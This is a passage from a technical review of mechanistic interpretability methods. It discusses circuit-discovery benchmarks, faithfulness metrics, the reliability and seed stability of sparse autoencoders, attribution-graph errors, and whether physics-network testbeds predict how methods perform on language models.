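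Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned this into a standard test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four language models and four kinds of task, including indirect object identification, arithmetic and school science questions. If m is the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for the other input, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

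f = [m(C) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)],

where m(nothing) is the margin after replacing every part. For example, if the full model prefers "Mary" by 4, replacing everything changes this to −4, and the circuit alone gives 3, then f = 7/8.

A bigger circuit usually has a higher f, so the benchmark calculates f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The *circuit–model distance*, in the last column of the table above, is the area between the curve of f against circuit size and the line f = 1, so zero is best. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1 if a circuit omits parts that push the model towards the wrong answer.

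On indirect object identification in GPT-2, Mueller and colleagues found that patching each connection exactly gave the lowest (best) distance, 0.02. EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that trains a mask all scored 0.03, and random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer with a known circuit for the same task. On that network, exact patching had an AUROC of only 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores, while the best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. They suggest that exact patching suffers in general because it tests one connection at a time, and because it is so slow that they had to use fewer examples. Since the distance and the AUROC were measured on different networks, the results don't show which measure is misleading, but rankings on testbeds may not carry over to other models.

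*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on this benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and got distances of 0.01 to 0.04 on indirect object identification in the four models. Another team averaged the scores of four methods and had the highest performance ratio in GPT-2, 2.43. There was no clear winner, and none of the new methods has a published score on the network with the known circuit.

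The benchmark also tests methods that look for one variable inside a language model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The sum 17 + 25 involves a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so if we replace the carry value in the first sum with the one from the second, a model that uses this variable should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method that Mueller and colleagues tried produced the expected answer in 54% of cases on average, and in 65% at the best layer. Across the benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than a layer's individual units. Carrying is only a hypothesis about how the model adds, so a low score could mean that the method failed or that the model uses another procedure.

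### Why a faithful circuit may not be the true one

The results from Tan and colleagues are the most direct evidence, because they scored the same methods on the same networks by both distance and recovery of the true connections. Edge subnetwork probing came second on distance, with 0.047, yet its circuits of the right size typically contained less than half of the true connections. EAP recovered more of them, but its distance was 0.168. The comparison isn't exact, because the distance averages over many circuit sizes, but the gap is large. Subnetwork probing trains its mask to preserve behaviour, so its good score on a test of preserved behaviour is unsurprising.

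A circuit can be faithful and still be wrong. Suppose three parts of a network add 3, 2 and −2 to the margin in favour of the correct answer, and the margin is zero without them. The full network then has a margin of 3. A circuit with only the first part also has a margin of 3, so f = 1, although it leaves out two parts that affect the margin.

The replacement values can also hide parts missing from a circuit, because patching can't detect processing that is the same for both inputs. In indirect object identification, when both prompts call for a name, a circuit can be perfectly faithful without the parts that work out that the next word should be a name.

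Bayat Makou and colleagues describe another problem with studies that select parts of a network and keep all of those parts' outgoing connections during the test. The circuit can then use connections the method never found, which makes it look better than it is. They also cite evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary.

A true circuit can also score poorly on a faithfulness test. Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the known circuits of their 16 main networks with average values. Accuracy ranged from 100% in two networks to zero in the one that computes the fraction of x's. They counted that network's answers as wrong if they were off by 0.05 or more, and its accuracy rose to 84% when they allowed errors of up to 0.25. Replacing many parts at once can put a network in a state it never normally reaches, and small errors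 matter more when the output is a number than when it is a category.

Circuits worked out by hand are also an unreliable standard for testing these methods. Gupta and colleagues found that some parts of GPT-2 outside its circuit for indirect object identification affected the answer more than some parts inside it.

### Programs and physics as sources of ground truth

Program-based testbeds specify the steps inside the network, but most physics-based ones specify only the process that generates the data. Unrolled networks are the main exception.

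| Testbed | Internal steps | Weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | All known | Set by the compiler, mostly zero | Short sequences of symbols or numbers |
| Program with strict training | Known for whole attention heads and MLPs, under the swaps used in training | Trained, with a natural-looking distribution | Short sequences of symbols or numbers |
| Unrolled network with fixed weights | All known | Set by the algorithm | Physical measurements |
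| Unrolled network with trained parts | Known only where the design fixes them | Partly trained | Physical measurements |
| Diffractive network | Light field known at every depth, purpose of each plate unknown | Trained | Images or light beams |
| PINN | Unknown | Trained | Positions and times |
| Transformer trained on physical data | Unknown | Trained | Simulations or measurements |

Strict training is probably the best compromise for testing circuit discovery, because it gives a list of correct connections and its weights are less obviously artificial than compiled ones. But a person or GPT-4 still wrote the mechanism, and training forced the network to use it, so tests on these networks can't show whether a method would recognise a mechanism that developed in ordinary training. The networks in the last three rows of the table did develop their own mechanisms, but a method's answers are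 much harder to check on them.

Differences between InterpBench's data and physics data affect the scores. Most InterpBench tasks have a small set of possible answers, so a small internal change often leaves the answer the same. Physical quantities vary continuously, so a slightly wrong circuit gives a slightly wrong number. Physics inputs also have realistic noise and correlations, whereas the inputs to InterpBench's program-based networks are random sequences.

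Strict training doesn't require a RASP program or symbolic data, and the indirect object identification network already uses a circuit from outside RASP. Researchers could instead use ISTA as the program, assigning its residuals and estimates to the layers of an ordinary reconstruction network and training the network on simulated measurements with the same three penalties. If training succeeded, the network would have known steps, trained weights and physical data. The 21 failures in 30 attempts suggest that this might take several tries.

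## How far do results on physics networks carry over to language models?

Failures on physics networks carry over to language models more reliably than successes, but only if we know what caused the failures. A method may succeed on a physics network because the data are smooth, the important quantities are known or the arithmetic is nearly linear, and language models mostly lack these advantages. Some failures come from the method itself, so we should expect them in any network.

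### Which conditions also hold in language models?

The argument for physics testbeds is that a method that found the known answer there should also work in language models, because the conditions it relied on hold in both. Success on a testbed doesn't establish that a language model meets those conditions. For example, the exact split of light between pixels in a diffractive network requires the network to be linear up to its last step.

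| Condition | Physics networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear computation | Exact up to the detector in diffractive networks, local in ReLU networks | Approximate, for small changes |
| Smooth activations that vary in few ways | Typical of PINNs | Not expected, since text is a sequence of distinct tokens |
| Known list of variables | Often, from the equation | Only for a few simple tasks |
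| Continuous outputs | Yes | Yes for the score of each possible token, no for the token chosen |
| Spatial locality | Common in images and equations | Weak |
| Number of features | A few known quantities | Unknown, with dictionaries of 100,000 directions or more |
| Attention | Only in transformers | Yes |
| Scale | From about 3,000 parameters to 109 million in the examples above | Up to 8 billion in the studies below, and far more in the largest models |

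Language models can respond almost linearly to small changes in their activations. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) removed one SAE direction from a layer of a small language model and predicted the effect on the next layer's SAE, treating the computation in between as linear. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, the median error was 12% of the true change. When Li removed all 16 active directions at once, the error rose to 67%. For single directions, attention was not the main source of error, since recomputing the attention weights exactly reduced the errors on five pairs of layers only from 1.3–3.3% to 1.1–2.6%, pooled over strong and weak interventions.

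A bigger problem is that nobody has a list of variables for language like the one an equation provides in physics. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches: starting with a concept and looking for the parts of a network that represent it, or dividing the network into parts and then working out what each one does. Most tests on physics networks take the first approach, using concepts from the equation. For language, researchers have to guess the concepts, and guesses can be badly wrong even in arithmetic. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) by using a Fourier transform, which researchers recognized only after the model had learned it.

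Locality also helps more in physics. Distance was a useful clue to the prior's influence in super-resolution, but it is a much weaker clue in text. In the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, the answer is the second word, far from where the model has to predict it.

The number of features matters because an SAE can work well on common features and miss rare ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of its largest activations, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, it recovered 43%, and three other designs only 7–9%, though all four still explained about 71% of the variance. A physics network with a few common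 quantities might never expose this weakness.

### When should a failure carry over?

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from known directions, so the assumption that a layer stores features linearly is true by construction. They argue that an SAE design that fails this easy test has little hope on a real language model. Their benchmark also reproduces several problems seen in language models, such as dictionaries that reconstruct activations well but contain poor features.

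This reasoning requires the testbed to be easier in every way that matters to the method, and physics networks aren't always. A PINN has fewer quantities to find than a language model, but its activations vary in so few independent ways that many dictionaries describe them equally well. An SAE could therefore give less consistent results on a PINN than on a language model.

Whether a result carries over to language models depends on whether the method or the data caused it. Occlusion counts the joint effect of two inputs twice, whether the inputs are a mass and a speed or two words. An SAE whose activations can't be negative needs two directions for a quantity that can have either sign. Patching one step at a time underestimates steps whose effects later steps undo, as in ISTA. These failures come from the methods, so they should carry over wherever the same situation arises. But probes succeeded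 on untrained networks for the heat equation because everything involved was smooth, and we have no reason to expect the same smoothness in text.

### Scores that untrained language models can match

Interpretability methods can also give convincing results on untrained language models, but for a different reason. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described what activated each of 100 directions per SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated that direction.

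In many settings, the SAEs from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests that an SAE can detect words in an ordinary untrained model because each word always enters as the same vector, and random layers preserve enough of it. One direction in an untrained model was active on the word "papers", which is easy to describe. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, but the average score didn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that these scores can't show that SAEs find something in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there.

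The result also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess transformers, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a concept in language often corresponds to a rare word, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to one symbol.

*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* provides the closest comparison in physics. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the activations of the Particle Transformer, which sorts jets into ten classes. They also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of the network and on activations shuffled separately in each channel. Reconstruction quality did not distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. The SAEs left 0.6–6.5% of the variance unexplained in the trained network and 0.6–3.7% in the untrained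 one.

They then used stricter tests. A direction passed if removing it changed the output more than expected by chance, if it matched a known property of jets or particles better than directions from the controls did, and if it reappeared in an SAE trained with a different random seed. The table shows the share of directions in a late layer that passed two of these tests, before correcting for the number of directions tested.

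| Test | Trained network | Shuffled activations | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | 7.5% | 0.37% | 0.27% |
| Matches a known property | 14.8% | 4.1% | 0.05% |

As a group, the trained network's directions clearly contain learned physics. But after the correction, none of the 12,211 directions passed all three tests. Training the SAEs on five times as many jets didn't change that.

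The physics results confirm a problem that was already known in language models. Heap and colleagues published their language-model results first, and the particle researchers cite them as their reason for using null networks. This is evidence that the two kinds of network share a weakness, but it doesn't show that a physics testbed would have predicted the problem in language models.

Korznikov and colleagues found a related weakness by randomising the SAE instead of the language model. They compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with versions that had some weights fixed at random values or kept close to them.

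| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through the directions | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the restricted versions is only partly random. It kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, so up to 36% of the direction's squared length could still come from training. Korznikov and colleagues still have good reason to conclude that high scores on these measures don't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features.

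### Do different training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. They paired the directions of two SAEs one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors. Only 42% of the directions were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were four times as large. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's directions appeared in no other SAE.

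This instability depends partly on the type and size of the SAE. SAEs that use ReLU with a penalty on large activations shared more directions than TopK SAEs did. Larger dictionaries shared fewer, which suggests that a small dictionary on a physics network could look more stable than the larger ones people use on language models.

In PINNs, by contrast, the overlap in features between seeds was close to chance. If we had assumed that this result would carry over, we would have predicted that language models share almost no features between seeds. Patil and colleagues attributed the low overlap to low effective rank, and later work on language models fits that explanation.

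Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a direction had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, although most directions reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's results, because the models differ and the matching used only decoder vectors. The unstable directions occupied a lower-dimensional subspace than the stable ones, and that subspace was roughly the same in every run. On artificial data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

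The unstable directions also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing four times as many of them, to make up for their being active less often, still did much less harm than removing stable ones. Treating every unmatched direction as an equally serious failure is therefore misleading.

The particle transformer shows the same contrast between single directions and groups. Removing all the directions that matched jet mass lowered accuracy by 0.039–0.091, compared with 0.005–0.017 for random groups of the same size and similar total activity. The drop was larger than for random groups in all three seeds and all three SAE settings tested. But at most 15% of the directions in one seed's group had a close match in the corresponding group from another seed. Claims about groups of directions may therefore carry over better than claims about individual directions.

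### Attribution graphs and close decisions

Researchers use *attribution graphs* to trace how features in one layer of a language model affect features in the next. They usually estimate each effect from a gradient, assuming that the same features stay active. Li shows that this assumption often fails for TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score, keep the highest scores and set the rest to zero.

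Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and an intervention in the previous layer lowers the score of feature B by 0.2.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

C replaces B. The graph predicts all the scores correctly but does not predict that C replaces B, so its error is 97% as large as the true change in activations.

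Such replacements are common in practice. Li studied five pairs of neighbouring layers in small Pythia models, using public SAEs that keep 16 or 32 of 32,768 features. In 74–89% of cases, setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next SAE kept. On the main Pythia-70M pair, the graph's median error was 74%. Adding the predicted changes to all the scores and reselecting the top features reduced this error to the 12% mentioned earlier.

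The SAE's selection rule is the main cause of the usual graph's error. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive score, so that one feature can't displace another, the graph's median error was only 7.5%. We should therefore expect the same problem in a physics network with TopK SAEs, such as the particle transformer, whenever several features have scores close to the cutoff.

Correcting the graph made it worse at predicting the language model's behaviour. Li tested this on 4,893 interventions in sentences where the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. The corrected graph's predictions of the difference between the two verbs' scores had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change at all. A graph can describe the SAE accurately and still mislead us about the network because the SAE leaves part of each activation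 unexplained. In the real model, a change in that part cancels some of the jump when features replace each other.

Graphs also depend on the seed. Li expressed the features from one training run as combinations of those from another. These combinations reproduced 85% of a graph when drawn from all the other run's features, but 47% when drawn only from its active ones. Most of the drop came from excluding features just below the cutoff. Two runs can therefore contain much the same information but produce graphs that look quite different.

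### The case for and against physics testbeds

Experiments on physics testbeds take little compute. The PhysSAE experiments took a few hours in total, whereas Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a powerful graphics card for each SAE they trained on a language model. Many physics networks are also trained by ordinary gradient descent, so they don't have the artificial weights that make compiled transformers a doubtful test.

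Known physics can also provide exact tests that are hard to devise for language. Replacing one particle in a jet with two that split its momentum and travel in the same direction leaves the jet's mass unchanged but raises its particle count. When the researchers made such changes, a linear readout of jet mass from the network moved about as much as a readout of the particle count. The network relies on the jet's mass, but its representation of mass changes when a particle is split this way.

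The particle study also includes a discovery that the researchers could check. Some SAE directions matched muons, a type of particle, although the network doesn't receive particle types. In the later of the two layers they examined, 94 of 112 such directions still responded mainly to muons after the researchers accounted for momentum and isolation from other particles. The network seems to recognize muons by their mass, which can be calculated from the simulated energies and momenta. Setting all the masses to zero lowered accuracy from 0.746 to 0.640, which shows that the network depends on them. The drop doesn't show how well a network trained without the masses would perform, because the altered jets were unlike the training data.

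The main objection is that passing an easy test may reveal little. The deletion test on the diffractive classifier couldn't distinguish occlusion from the exact formula, so it doesn't show which would work better on a more complicated network. A probe for the terms of Burgers' equation has to find only a few quantities, which researchers choose in advance. Neither test involves thousands of rare features or concepts that nobody has named.

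Synthetic activations avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose how many features there are and how often they occur. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses them to test SAE benchmarks. It compares 35 SAEs (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) with three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one built from the true features. A good benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last. But synthetic activations don't come from a network that performs a task, so researchers can't use them to test whether a feature affects a network's behaviour.

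### Do rankings on one testbed predict rankings on another?

A testbed could still be useful if it ranked methods in the same order as language models do. To measure the agreement between two rankings, we can use the Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1).

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

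Suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one network and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. Four of them move by one place, so Σd² = 4 and the Spearman correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Even a correlation this high could arise by chance, since 8 of the 120 possible orderings, or 6.7%, give a correlation of at least 0.8. With five methods, the correlation must be at least 0.9 for this probability to fall below 5%.

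Mueller and colleagues provide the data for a larger comparison. They scored ten circuit-finding methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2, in Qwen 2.5 and in their small transformer with a known circuit. Their published scores give these correlations, with tied methods sharing an average rank:

| Networks compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and GPT-2 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
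| Known circuit and Qwen 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Exact patching strongly affects the comparison because it ranked last on the known circuit, first on GPT-2 and ninth on Qwen. It was also tested on fewer examples than the other methods, which is some reason to leave it out. Without it, the rankings on the two language models agree closely with each other, but less closely with the ranking on the testbed.

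The lower agreement is weak evidence against relying on the testbed's ranking, because it could come from the difference in metrics rather than from the networks. The testbed scores are AUROCs, while the language-model scores are circuit–model distances. Seven of the ten methods are also variants of the same gradient-based approximation, so the comparison contains less independent information than one between ten unrelated methods would.

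Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same measure to compare strictly trained, compiled and ordinary networks on the same 11 tasks. But the networks were all small and the tasks were artificial. No published study appears to have ranked the same methods on both a physics network and a language model, so we don't know whether a method's rank on one predicts its rank on the other.
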